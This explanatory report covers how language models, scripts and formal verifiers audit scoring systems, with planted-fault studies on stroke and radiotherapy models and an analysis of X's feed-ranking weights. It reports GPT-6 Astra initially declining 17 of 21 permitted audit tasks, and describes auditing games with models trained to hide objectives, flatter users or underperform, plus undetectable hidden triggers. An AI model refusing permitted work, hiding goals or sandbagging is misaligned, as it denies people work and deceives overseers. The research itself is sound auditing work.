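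Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights but no tools. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks, including all 15 with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold but only one of the three with a trigger. These diagnoses came from the weights. When Nusrat and Nusrat withheld the weights, the model ranked the same rule as most likely to be broken every time and got the direction of the error wrong.

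Opus 5.5 was much worse at recognizing a network with nothing wrong. It cleared two of five healthy networks on its own and a third only when forced to answer, calling that verdict tentative. It raised a false alarm about the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this result more important than the detection rate, since a hospital needs to know when a model is safe to use. In their four pilot networks, Opus 5.5 found the planted flaw but missed an accidental one that sent about a quarter of requests with a missing structure to automated planning.

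Simple calculations found most of the same flaws. A network that ignores a rule tends to have small weights on that rule's inputs, and comparing the average size of these weights identified the ignored rule in all 12 networks. The switch-on points, calculated as in the age example, revealed the shifted thresholds. In the three shifted networks, the first unit for the spinal cord switched on 2.5 to 2.7 gray too late. In the other networks with such a unit, the error was at most 0.03 gray. However, Nusrat and Nusrat chose these calculations knowing which kinds of flaw to look for, which the language model had to work out for itself.

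Testing was even faster. Running all the networks on about 400,000 requests and comparing their decisions with the protocol took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. An auditor of a credit or welfare score usually can't do this, because no protocol gives the right score for each person.

### Familiar answers to unfamiliar networks

A language model that correctly names a network's purpose may have recognized a familiar type of network instead of working out what it computes. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters, again using Opus 5.5 without tools. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Opus 5.5 recognized the dataset, partly because the last layer's weights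 separate vehicles from animals.

Ahmed then renumbered the classes. The model still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order of CIFAR-10, so it described vehicles as four-legged animals. Its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong. It made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite photos with 99.6% accuracy. It correctly linked one output to a green feature, but labeled that output "frog" when it stood for trees. It assigned 70% confidence to the claim that the network had been trained on animal photos.

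Most of these tests were single runs, and Ahmed does not rule out that other models, or the same one with tools, would do better. The inputs of a credit score have names, so a language model has less to guess. But the same habit could lead it to report the effects that inputs usually have on credit scores and miss the unusual effect an auditor is looking for.

### Calculation mattered more than access to the weights

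In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang designed networks that familiarity would not help anyone interpret. They simulated groups of 20,000 patients with brain hemorrhage. Most of the networks took ten clinical inputs and ten invented laboratory values with no medical meaning. In some groups, the risk rose once one laboratory value passed 6. In others, it rose only when two laboratory values were both high, and in the rest the laboratory values had no effect.

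Liu and Yang trained networks with 105 to 38,401 weights on these patients. For each network, GPT-6 Astra had to write a simpler copy made of linear, hinge and product terms. Astra passed if the planted relationship had the right sign in the copy and was at least half as strong as in the network. It worked in one of three ways: from the weights alone, with a tool that ran calculations on the weights, or with a tool that ran calculations but returned only the network's predictions. The table shows how often Astra passed. A dash marks a combination that Liu and Yang did not test.

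| Weights | Weights, no tools | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Four out of six overstates how well the reading of the 3,457-weight networks went. The copies of these networks had R² values between 0.33 and 0.88. For networks of the same size with nothing planted, R² ranged from −0.54 to 0.88, where a negative value means the copy was worse than always predicting the average. Astra explained that it could not do all the arithmetic it had planned. Instead, it calculated the network's slope for one typical patient and applied that slope to everyone, which gave a correct answer for that patient but poor answers for others.

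With the calculator, the model recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Its copies had R² values of at least 0.88. Seeing the weights made no measurable difference. Three other GPT-6 models with the calculator were about as accurate.

This supports the view that queries are enough for many audits, but the conditions were favorable. Astra's code could request unlimited predictions from the calculator, whereas an operator may allow an outside auditor only a few thousand. The networks were also smooth functions of at most 20 inputs, and Liu and Yang did not test gradient-boosted trees or systems with hundreds of inputs. They caution that the results may not carry over to real clinical data.

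Liu and Yang also asked Astra to find the group whose log-odds were 1.6 too low in the network trained on under-reported deaths. At first, Astra declined 17 of 21 such tasks across audits and repairs, often because the request did not state a reference for "too low". After they added a paragraph telling it to choose a reference and name it, it declined none of 24. With the calculator, it then found the group, women farmers over 65, in all six runs by comparing the network with an additive model it had fitted itself. On a network trained on correct records, it raised one false alarm in six runs.

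A short script that tried combinations of up to three yes/no conditions and an age limit found nearly the same group, women farmers over 70, in less than a second. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang knew what form the error took when they wrote it. Another script, which fitted a small decision tree to the errors of an additive model, missed the group.

An accurate reading can still mislead an auditor about the world. In networks with nothing planted, Astra listed between three and eight unexpected relationships per run. These relationships were in the networks, usually as changes of 0.3 to 0.5 in log-odds across a laboratory value's whole range, but they were by-products of training. Retraining does not always expose such by-products. Three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients all learned the same interaction, which was absent from the formula used to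 generate the patients. Gao and Sun's test, which trains two models on separate halves of the data, could fail in the same way if the training method itself causes the pattern.

Changing the network is the only task that requires its weights, and Astra was worst at it. When Liu and Yang asked it to raise the log-odds of the affected group by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged, it raised everyone's by 0.8. A smooth network cannot change that abruptly at age 65, so adding 0.8 to everyone minimizes the largest error. With a calculator and a stated tolerance, Astra raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 and shifted other patients' by 0.2 on average. A script did slightly better in 0.2 seconds.

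### Taking larger networks apart

Researchers try to split language models into parts that people can understand. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes how the company did this with a language model of 67 million parameters. The method splits each of the model's 24 weight matrices into simple pieces that add up exactly to the original matrix. Each piece detects one pattern in the numbers coming in and adds one pattern to the numbers going out.

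There are countless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method looks for pieces that the model rarely needs. A second network learns to predict which pieces matter for a given text. During training, the software searches for combinations of pieces that were predicted to be unnecessary but whose full or partial removal would change the model's output. When it finds them, it corrects both the pieces and the predictions. This produced about 10,000 pieces, many of them active in recognizable contexts. One responded to the eyes of emoticons such as ";)". After Goodfire changed it, the model completed every emoticon as a shocked face. The edit had few side effects, though ordinary retraining did somewhat better.

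A more direct approach is to examine what each weight does. Researchers have removed individual weights from a model and had a separate language model briefly describe the texts on which each removal changed the first model's predictions. They then checked the descriptions on new texts. In sparse networks, where most weights are zero, 12% to 31% of the weights had a description that passed this check. The share was lower in ordinary networks.

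Both methods have so far produced results for language models, and they may not yet be much help to an auditor of a credit or fraud score. Goodfire says that its method works on any neural network architecture, but it would not apply to gradient-boosted trees, which have no weight matrices to split. The auditor would also need records as well as the model file, because deciding which pieces matter requires realistic cases. A list of 10,000 pieces would still need summarizing. The approach might be most useful for explaining why a network treats a group strangely once queries have shown that it does.

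All of these methods may miss rules that affect very few people. In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to recognize 16 secret strings of 64 yes/no values, using near misses as counterexamples. When the networks had three hidden layers, the best search method recovered an average of 1.7 of the 16 strings. A model trained to read such weights recovered 1.8 with its 16 best guesses. Nobody had tried to disguise these strings. Nusrat and Nusrat cite work showing that a developer who wants to hide a trigger can build one that no efficient inspection of the weights will find.

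### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses the parameters to prove that a model obeys a stated rule for every permitted input. In the age example, the slopes of the three straight pieces are 0, 0.08 and 0.02. None is negative, so the predicted risk never falls as age rises. Querying the model at selected ages could show that this is very likely, but would leave the ages in between unchecked.

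Larger networks have too many regions to check separately, so verifiers start with rough bounds. Suppose an auditor wants to prove that the log-odds in the age example never exceed 1 for patients up to 100. At those ages, h₁ lies between 0 and 5, and h₂ between 0 and 3. Combining the worst value of each gives −2 + 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 0 = 2, which is above 1, so this bound doesn't prove the rule. But these two values can't occur together, because h₁ is 5 only at age 100, when h₂ is 3.

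The verifier therefore checks two cases. If the second unit is off, the patient is at most 70 and the log-odds are at most −0.4. If the second unit is on, the log-odds equal −1.8 + 0.02 × age, which is at most 0.2. Both upper bounds are below 1, so the rule holds.

Each unit that the verifier has to split this way can double the number of cases. The 433-parameter radiotherapy networks have 32 hidden units, which allows up to 4.3 billion on/off combinations. With 128 units, there are up to 3.4 × 10³⁸. Verifiers can skip most of these, because some units are always on or always off for the permitted inputs, and a single bound can rule out many cases together. But in the worst case, computation time still grows exponentially, so complete proofs are mostly practical for small networks.

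A complete verifier either proves that a network follows a rule or returns a case where it doesn't. Nusrat and Nusrat expect one to do better than a language model on networks as small as theirs, although they did not run the comparison. It would find the hidden triggers, because these break the protocol. But four of the five healthy networks also made between one and seven errors each in about 417,000 test requests, so the verifier would return a counterexample for at least those four. The auditor would then have to decide whether errors that rare matter.

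Most scoring systems have no such protocol, but an auditor can still check narrower rules, such as that an additional missed payment never lowers the predicted risk, or that changing only an applicant's recorded gender never moves the log-odds by more than 0.1. The rule also has to define which inputs are possible, or the verifier may return an impossible counterexample, such as a parent with no children. A proof covers only the faults that someone wrote a rule against, and it doesn't show whether the model's patterns hold in the world.

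A proof may also fail to cover the system as it runs, for example if it assumes exact arithmetic. Several of Opus 5.5's repairs to the radiotherapy networks used weights of 100,000 or more. These repairs worked in ordinary arithmetic, but many systems use less precise 16-bit numbers to save time. In that format, most of these repaired networks produced undefined scores and sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a specialist.

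## Using language models as auditors and testing them with planted faults

An auditor who can only query a system can have a language model design the queries. The language model receives a list of the inputs and their meanings, along with a tool that runs code the language model writes and returns only the system's predictions. The language model makes up cases, submits them and uses the predictions to decide what to try next. It then reports claims specific enough for another program to check, such as "the log-odds jump by 1.0 above age 69" rather than "the system treats older people strangely".

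With such a tool, GPT-6 Astra found the affected women farmers in Liu and Yang's simulated data every time. Three other GPT-6 models each tried once. Two set the group's age limit at 70 instead of 65, and the third missed the group. Two of the three also reported a fault in the network trained on correct records.

Those networks were smooth functions fitted to simulated patients. Models trained on real patients contain natural irregularities, which can hide a fault or look like one. Liu and Yang's second study therefore used the stroke models.

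### A blind test on 32 stroke models

Liu and Yang trained the models on 11,749 patients who joined the International Stroke Trial by March 1995 and set aside the 7,686 who joined later. They trained each of the four kinds of model twice, once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency at six months, which gave eight models. Liu and Yang then made three faulty copies of every model, one for each kind of fault:

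- **Group:** The log-odds were 1.0 too low for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost half their field of vision.
- **Reversal:** An established risk factor worked backwards. If drowsiness added 0.8 to the log-odds in the clean model, it subtracted 0.8 in the copy.
- **Step:** The log-odds jumped up or down by 1.0 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

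Liu and Yang gave the 24 faulty copies and the 8 clean models random labels, and Astra audited each one in three separate sessions. In each session, Astra had to produce a stand-in, a list of problems, which could be empty, and a list of unexpected relationships. The prompt did not mention planted faults, but it did describe the three kinds of problem to look for.

The tool added the fault to the model's output. Before the first audit, Liu and Yang noticed that the tool's error messages would have exposed the code that did so, and they fixed this to keep Astra blind. After the 96 audits, they searched every tool call for attempts to look inside the tool and found none. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls, each of which could request as many predictions as the code could process in a minute.

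A tighter limit on queries could matter a lot. Liu and Yang note that the language model in Nusrat and Nusrat's study did worse when it had a limited number of queries and no calculator than when it worked from the weights.

### Faults found and missed

Liu and Yang report that Astra's stand-ins matched the stroke models more closely, with a mean absolute difference of 0.126 log-odds, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's shorter ones. But Astra's had a median of 128 terms, too many for a clinician to take in at a glance. The neural networks were the hardest to copy, although Liu and Yang had expected the trees to be. Loading the weights of the two clean networks into the tool raised their average R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

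A program checked whether Astra had found each planted fault, using rules Liu and Yang had set beforehand. For a reversal, Astra had to name the right input. For a step, it also had to give the right direction and roughly the right position. For a group, at least half of all the patients in either the reported or the planted group had to be in both, and the reported error had to be at least half the size of the planted one.

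By these rules, Astra found the fault in 69 of 72 audits (96%). It audited each of the 24 models three times, finding 23 of the faults every time and missing the other every time, so repeating the audit did not help. Because the repeated audits always agreed, the 72 audits carry only as much information as 24 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. Treating all 72 as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of 88% to 99%.

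The fault that Astra missed was the smallest reversal, of an effect that averaged 0.29 log-odds. The other reversals involved effects of 0.44 to 1.75. A fault that affected few people could still be easy to find. Reversing the effect of unconsciousness changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but by an average of 3.85, and Astra caught it in all three audits.

Liu and Yang also wrote a script that used only queries, and it found all 24 faults. It searched for groups defined by up to three conditions, looked for the largest step in each finely measured input, and checked the direction of ten established risk factors. Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing the three kinds of fault and gave it the list of risk factors, whereas Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and devise the search itself. An auditor who already knows what to look for may therefore need only a script, while a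 language model could be more useful for deciding what to look for.

### Why most reported problems failed the check

Astra reported 1,132 problems in the 96 audits, far more than the 24 planted faults could account for. A program could check 1,089 of them against the audited model. A reported step or group passed if the model's log-odds shifted by at least 0.25 in the reported direction, and a reported reversal passed if the input's average effect had the wrong sign. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, but 60% did.

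| Kind of problem | Checkable | Passed | Real but under 0.25 | True only for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Reversal | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Group | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described small steps that the models really contained. The output of gradient-boosted trees changes in steps, and so did that of the additive model, which Liu and Yang also fitted by boosting. Astra found many of these steps and reported them with the sizes it had measured. The steps that failed the check had a median size of 0.15, enough to raise a 20% risk to about 22.5%. Audits of these two kinds of model listed about 20 problems on average, compared with 1.5 for the logistic regressions.

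Liu and Yang sorted the failed reports into these classes after seeing the results, and a step of any size could count as real. One in eight of the small steps was below 0.05. Most of these reports were therefore accurate, but many were useless to a hospital.

The 164 reports that the program could not find in the model, 15% of those it could check, are more worrying. Some may be true only of the patient profile that Astra invented. The program could not find 9% of reported steps, 33% of groups and 55% of reversals. Claims that a model uses a risk factor backwards therefore need checking most, even though they may sound the most serious.

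Astra also rarely recognized a clean model, listing at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The order of the list helps somewhat, because the planted fault came first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it. In the audits of clean models, the first problem listed passed the check in six and was absent from the model in 11.

Suppose 10 of 100 hospital models have a fault like the planted ones. At these rates, Astra would put the fault first for about nine of them, but it would also list problems for about 79 of the 90 models without one. Using a program to check the first problem on each list would reduce those 79 to about 23. These 23 models would have real irregularities, and someone would still have to decide whether any of the irregularities mattered.

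An auditor can make that choice easier by counting how many decisions each irregularity changes. If a hospital flags patients above a 30% risk, removing an upward step of 0.15 changes the decision only for patients above the step whose predicted risk is between 30% and about 33%. If few real patients fall in that range, the step can go to the bottom of the list.

The language model can also check its own claims before it reports them. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, had a language model split its draft explanation into separate claims, test the doubtful ones with queries, and remove or rewrite those that the queries contradicted. The audited models played a survival video game, and the explanations were judged by whether they led to correct predictions of what the player would do in altered situations. With the queries, 46% of the predictions were correct,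 compared with 20% for the best existing method. When the language model reconsidered its draft without new queries, only 18% were correct.

### Relationships that did not hold in later patients

A problem report is a claim about the model, and querying the model can settle it. Astra's unexpected relationships were also claims about patients, so Liu and Yang tested them on patients who had joined the trial later. A relationship held if it had the stated direction and was statistically significant after adjusting for all 25 inputs. Only 11% of Astra's relationships met this standard, compared with 6% of random pairs. Some of the others may be real but too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients.

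A conventional statistical search of the training data did better, with 28% of its 101 relationships holding in later patients. That comparison favors the search, because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that were also significant in the training data, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% for Astra and 30% for the search. Removing duplicates left Astra with 19 relationships that held, 16 of which the search had also found.

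Someone with the training data would therefore have learned little about stroke patients from the audit beyond what an ordinary analysis would have shown. An outside auditor usually lacks those data and so cannot filter the list. Astra's own estimates of which relationships would hold were only a weak guide, with a C statistic of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

### Earlier tests with known answers

Liu and Yang's method builds on earlier tests in which researchers knew what an auditor should find. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 small functions and had language models query each one to work out what it did. Some functions had a fault that affected only certain inputs, such as one that returned a country's capital except for countries in South America. When a language model answered with code, a program ran it and compared its outputs with the original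 function's.

GPT-4, the best of the models tested, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often captured the general behavior but missed small faulty regions. It also tended to start by testing common words such as "apple" and "dog", which revealed nothing about a function that responded only to, say, spiders. Giving it a few examples to start from, including some relevant ones, raised its success on one type of function from 56% to 89%. An auditor of a decision system could similarly supply real records as starting points. Some weaker models invented outputs without running the function, which is a good reason to log every query.

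In 2025, researchers began to hold auditing games, in which teams of people investigate a language model without knowing what its developers have hidden in it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these games. In one, three of four teams discovered that the model had a hidden objective. In the other, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. A team can investigate a given model only once, because afterwards the team knows what was hidden.

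Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with a language model that could repeat the game. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the models, and in 58% when it also had the best additional tool, which needed no access to the models' internals. Averaged over the tools, its success rate also varied with the training method used to plant the behavior, from 22% for the hardest method to 51% for the easiest.

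These figures do not measure how often the auditor would report a problem in a clean model, because all 56 models had something planted. The scoring also did not penalize over-reporting, since the auditor could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. An auditor like Astra, which lists problems in almost every clean model, would not be penalized for its false reports under these rules.

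### Designing a test for any auditor

The same kind of test works whether the auditor is a language model, a script or a hired examiner. The tester starts with models like those the auditor will examine in practice, plants faults in some copies and leaves the others unchanged. The auditor must not know which copies have faults, and the tester should commit to the judging rules before seeing any answers.

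Planted faults should vary in size and in how they enter the model. Nearly all of Liu and Yang's faults were large, so their study shows that Astra can find a shift of 1.0 log-odds but not how small a shift it can detect. They also added the faults to the outputs of finished models, whereas real faults usually come from the training data, as in their earlier network trained on data with under-reported deaths.

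A planted reversal also separates what the auditor found from what it already knew. Kim and colleagues warn that on familiar data a language model can seem to explain another model well just by predicting the usual outcome. The International Stroke Trial is public, so Astra may know its results, but relying on that knowledge would lead it to the wrong answer about a model in which drowsiness lowers the predicted risk of death.

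Testers use the clean copies to measure false alarms. Nobody planted faults in these copies, but they may contain accidental ones, as one of Nusrat and Nusrat's pilot networks did. A program should therefore check the reports about clean copies too, before the tester counts them as false.

The number of models limits what a test can show. An auditor who finds all 24 planted faults could still miss up to 12% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 5% would require finding all of 59 planted faults. An auditor who correctly clears all eight clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 31%.

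The judging program needs a test as well. Before scoring circuits built by language models, *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) submitted deliberately broken circuits to make sure the program rejected them. Testers should also try the audit with a script or another simple method, to show how hard the faults are to find.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the records of research by AI agents and tested how well a language model and human reviewers could find them. The language model scored 96.5% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. Human reviewers who could question such a model reported errors that matched the planted ones at nine times the rate of reviewers who had only the paper and the code.

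### Unannounced faults and hundreds of inputs

Astra was told which kinds of fault to look for, and it had only 25 inputs to search. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what a language model would find without being told the kind of fault.

An experiment with people suggests that telling auditors a fault may be present helps them find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people whether they would recommend image classifiers that identified dog breeds. Some classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal, such as a tag or a blurred background, that the researchers had planted in the training images. Participants saw explanations of the classifiers' predictions, but only one group knew that such signals might be present. No explanation method helped the other group find the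 fault. Only one method helped the group that knew, and only when the signal was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some explanation methods. Neither study let people design their own queries, so a language model that can do so might be better at finding unannounced faults.

Gou and colleagues come closer to that situation. They gave language models six hours to rebuild 18 electronic circuits, including processors and image decoders, from queries alone. In the harder version, most of the inputs and outputs had no meaningful names, and nobody told the language models what the circuit was for. The circuits also have memory, so their output can depend on earlier inputs. Astra, one of the six language models, produced a copy that passed every hidden test in 20 of 54 attempts (37%). The average for all six was 16%.

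A single wrong output in one test was enough to fail, which is a stricter standard than an audit needs. But the failures show how an auditor can miss a rare rule. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5's copy of a network circuit failed 25 of 169 tests because Opus had never tried the address 255.255.255.255, which the original handled differently from all others. In another attempt on the same circuit, Astra never sent an unusual type of request, so it missed the circuit's reply. In one attempt where Astra had the names of the inputs, it tried 12 types of request, found the reply and passed every test.

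Credit and welfare scores usually have named inputs, which should help in the same way. However, the language model fully copied an unnamed circuit only when it had recognized at least the general type of circuit. The designs were public, so it may have remembered some of them, which it could not do with a lender's private model.

More inputs also mean more places to hide a fault and more irregularities to report. The stroke models have only three finely measured inputs, yet audits of the tree models listed an average of 19 problems. At that rate, an audit of a score with 30 such inputs would list nearly 200.

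Researchers could use Rotterdam's score to test auditors at this scale. Versluis has already trained new versions of it on the artificial records that the journalists published. A tester could plant undisclosed kinds of faults in some of those versions, leave others unchanged, and give an auditor only the input list and a limited number of queries.

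## Systems with many outputs and several stages

Rotterdam's model gave each welfare recipient one score, and the city worked down the list from the highest score. A system that fills a social media feed has to pick a few posts out of millions for each user every time they open the app. It works in stages and makes many predictions about each post, so an auditor first has to decide which output to explain.

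X has published code for its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient example. In the notes to that code, X (2026) describes these stages:

1. The system collects candidates. It takes recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts by strangers. To find those, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
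2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and posts the user has already seen.
3. For each remaining post, a neural network predicts the probability of 15 actions by this user, including a like, a reply and a report.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score.
5. It lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts by strangers, and keeps the posts with the highest scores.
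6. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent content.

The network relies on the user's record of likes, replies and shares, and X says it has removed every input that engineers designed by hand. An auditor therefore has no list of 315 named inputs to go through. The auditor can instead ask how the feed would change if the user had not liked a particular post.

The record also grows with every reaction, so the system's outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose a user clicks on 10% of political posts and 5% of sports posts, and each day's feed contains the two topics in proportion to the previous day's clicks. A feed that starts half political is 67% political on the second day, 80% on the third and 89% on the fourth, although the user's tastes never changed. An auditor who examined only the first day would see a balanced feed.

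### How weights turn predictions into a ranking

Suppose a system predicts only likes and replies, with weights of 1 and 20.

| Item | Like probability | Reply probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 |

B ranks higher, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like A. With a like weight of 1, B ranks higher whenever the reply weight is above 3.75.

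An auditor can work out from the weights alone how the system trades one action against another. Here, one extra percentage point of reply probability makes up for a loss of 20 points of like probability. But the auditor can't work out from the weights alone which action has more influence on the order of posts, because that also depends on how much the predictions vary. If like probabilities typically differ by 0.03 between posts and reply probabilities by 0.001, the like terms differ by 0.03 and the reply terms by only 0.02, so likes have more influence even though their weight is a twentieth as large.

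The weights also don't show why the network predicts five times as many replies to B. People might reply because B asks a good question or because it insults them.

Later stages can reverse the result. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the settings that X published in August 2026. A post by a stranger keeps 75% of its score, and repeated posts by one author can keep as little as 25%. If B comes from a stranger, its score falls to 0.165 and it still ranks above A. If B's author already has several posts in the feed, B's score could fall to 0.055, which would put it below A.

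### What X's code let outsiders establish

Twitter (now X) first published its ranking code on March 31, 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered the weights the most important part of the release. Twitter kept them in a file separate from the code because its engineers changed them often, and had to publish that file too. The weights covered ten actions, according to a table from the software vendor PostEverywhere. Antipov gives the weights from August 2026.

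| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The highest weight in 2023 was 75, for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. In August 2026 the highest was 20, for sharing a post by copying its link. On likes and replies alone, B would have scored higher than A under either set of weights, since a reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and 10 times as much in 2026. The lower ratio doesn't prove that replies had less influence in 2026, because X had also replaced the model that predicts them.

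In 2023, outsiders could not calculate a score for any real post. Twitter withheld the trained models and the data, which Narayanan considers unavoidable because releasing them would violate users' privacy. *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP, found that the sets of inputs were also missing or incomplete. According to igorbrigadir's *awesome twitter algo*, all but seven of the configuration files were missing. Most of the code for detecting posts that break the rules was missing too; Twitter feared people would use it to game the system.

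The published weights also went out of date. CSMaP quotes an early reader who found that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, not 13.5, and Narayanan noted that Twitter had already changed the file once. The trade publication Social Media Today reported that X then failed to keep the code current, despite a promise from its owner, Elon Musk. Amnesty International (2025) used the public code to assess X's recommendations a year after false claims about a murderer's origins spread there and racist riots broke out in Britain. Such an assessment is reliable only to the extent that the live system still matches the code.

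PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X published code for its new system on January 20, 2026. The formula in the May version had no numbers, but X supplied a small trained model that anyone could run. On August 13, X added the weights, the filters and the code that trains and runs the production model. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, an X vice president told TechCrunch that outsiders could now run the ranker. However, the data X supplied to run it on is synthetic, so outsiders can check how a set of probabilities becomes a score, but not which probabilities the live model gives to a particular user's posts.

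The August weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of likes and reports. X's engineers added a note explaining this the next day, after people divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like, so on average the report term takes away less than 47% of what the like term adds (468 ÷ 1,000).

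Outsiders can now also follow changes to the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick tracked the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in the latest release and called this a bigger penalty. But the weight of a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. It rose from the equivalent of 2.2 copied links to 2.8, because the weight of a copied link stayed at 20. Only the ratios between weights affect the order, so an auditor has to state which other weight a change is measured against.

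Mick also found a rule that stops counting predicted replies for posts written to attract replies, but the switch that turns it on was not in the public code. In July 2026 Musk promised to let third parties check that the running system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). To replay X's recommendations the way credit decisions can be replayed, auditors would need the user's history and the candidate posts exactly as they were when the user opened the app.

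### Faults that appear only in the combination

Suppose A and B differ only in that B has hostile wording. An auditor who explains each prediction separately finds that hostile wording lowers the like prediction by 0.03 and raises the reply prediction by 0.008. Both explanations are correct, and neither suggests a problem. But the effect on the score is −0.03 × 1 + 0.008 × 20 = +0.13, so the system promotes hostile wording.

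Something like this happened at X. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, as saying that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger. The predictor could have been perfectly accurate, since angry replies count as replies. To reduce ragebait, X multiplied the predictor's output by 15 for posts by friends, which changed its weight in the ranking but not the predictor itself. Bier says that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer had not noticed an improvement.

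A large weight can also magnify a small prediction error. With the August weights, a like probability of 0.05 adds 0.025 to a post's score, and a report probability of 0.00005 subtracts 0.012. Suppose the network predicts 0.00015 for posts in a certain dialect, although readers report them no more often than others. Those posts lose another 0.023, almost all that the like term added. In 100,000 views, the network would predict 15 reports and users would make 5. Few auditors would notice that difference in an accuracy figure for the report predictor.

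When a system's score is a weighted sum of its outputs, the auditor can combine the separate explanations of those outputs by multiplying each one by its output's weight and adding the results, as in the calculation for hostile wording. This also works for Shapley values. It fails once the system sorts and filters the posts, because those steps are not sums. For example, some of X's safety labels keep a post out of strangers' feeds but leave it visible to the author's followers. The post may still have a high score, and regular readers react as usual, but the author stops gaining new readers.

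Small differences at several stages can also compound into a large one. Suppose posts in a minority language survive each of three stages (candidate collection, ranking and the last filter) at 80% of the rate of other posts. An auditor who tolerates a 20% shortfall at each stage would approve all three, but the posts would reach users at 51% of the rate of other posts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Choosing what to explain

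The auditor should start with the result the complaint is about. If authors say that X suppresses them, that result is how often strangers see their posts. If users say that their feeds make them angry, it is the share of posts they see that are hostile. Researchers call the number of times people see a post its exposure. The auditor should weight each post by the share of users who scroll far enough to see it, so that posts far down the feed count for less.

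Exposure depends on competing scores as well as an item's own. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, and Narayanan warns against reading this as two to four times the reach. Doubling A's score from 0.09 to 0.18 would not change the ranking, because B has 0.22. If B had 0.17, the same doubling would move A to the top.

An auditor of a single feed would naturally explain why one post ranked above another. For each action, the auditor multiplies the difference between the two posts' probabilities by the action's weight. B gains 0.16 from replies and loses 0.03 from likes, which accounts for its lead of 0.13. Comparing pairs also removes influences that don't affect the order. A very active user might be twice as likely to take any action on any post, so an attribution for one score could rank the user's activity as the most important input. But doubling every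 probability doubles both scores, so B stays ahead.

X's design makes such comparisons easier because the network predicts reactions to each post without information about the other candidates. The auditor can calculate the two scores separately and then apply the adjustments for repeated authors and for authors the user doesn't follow.

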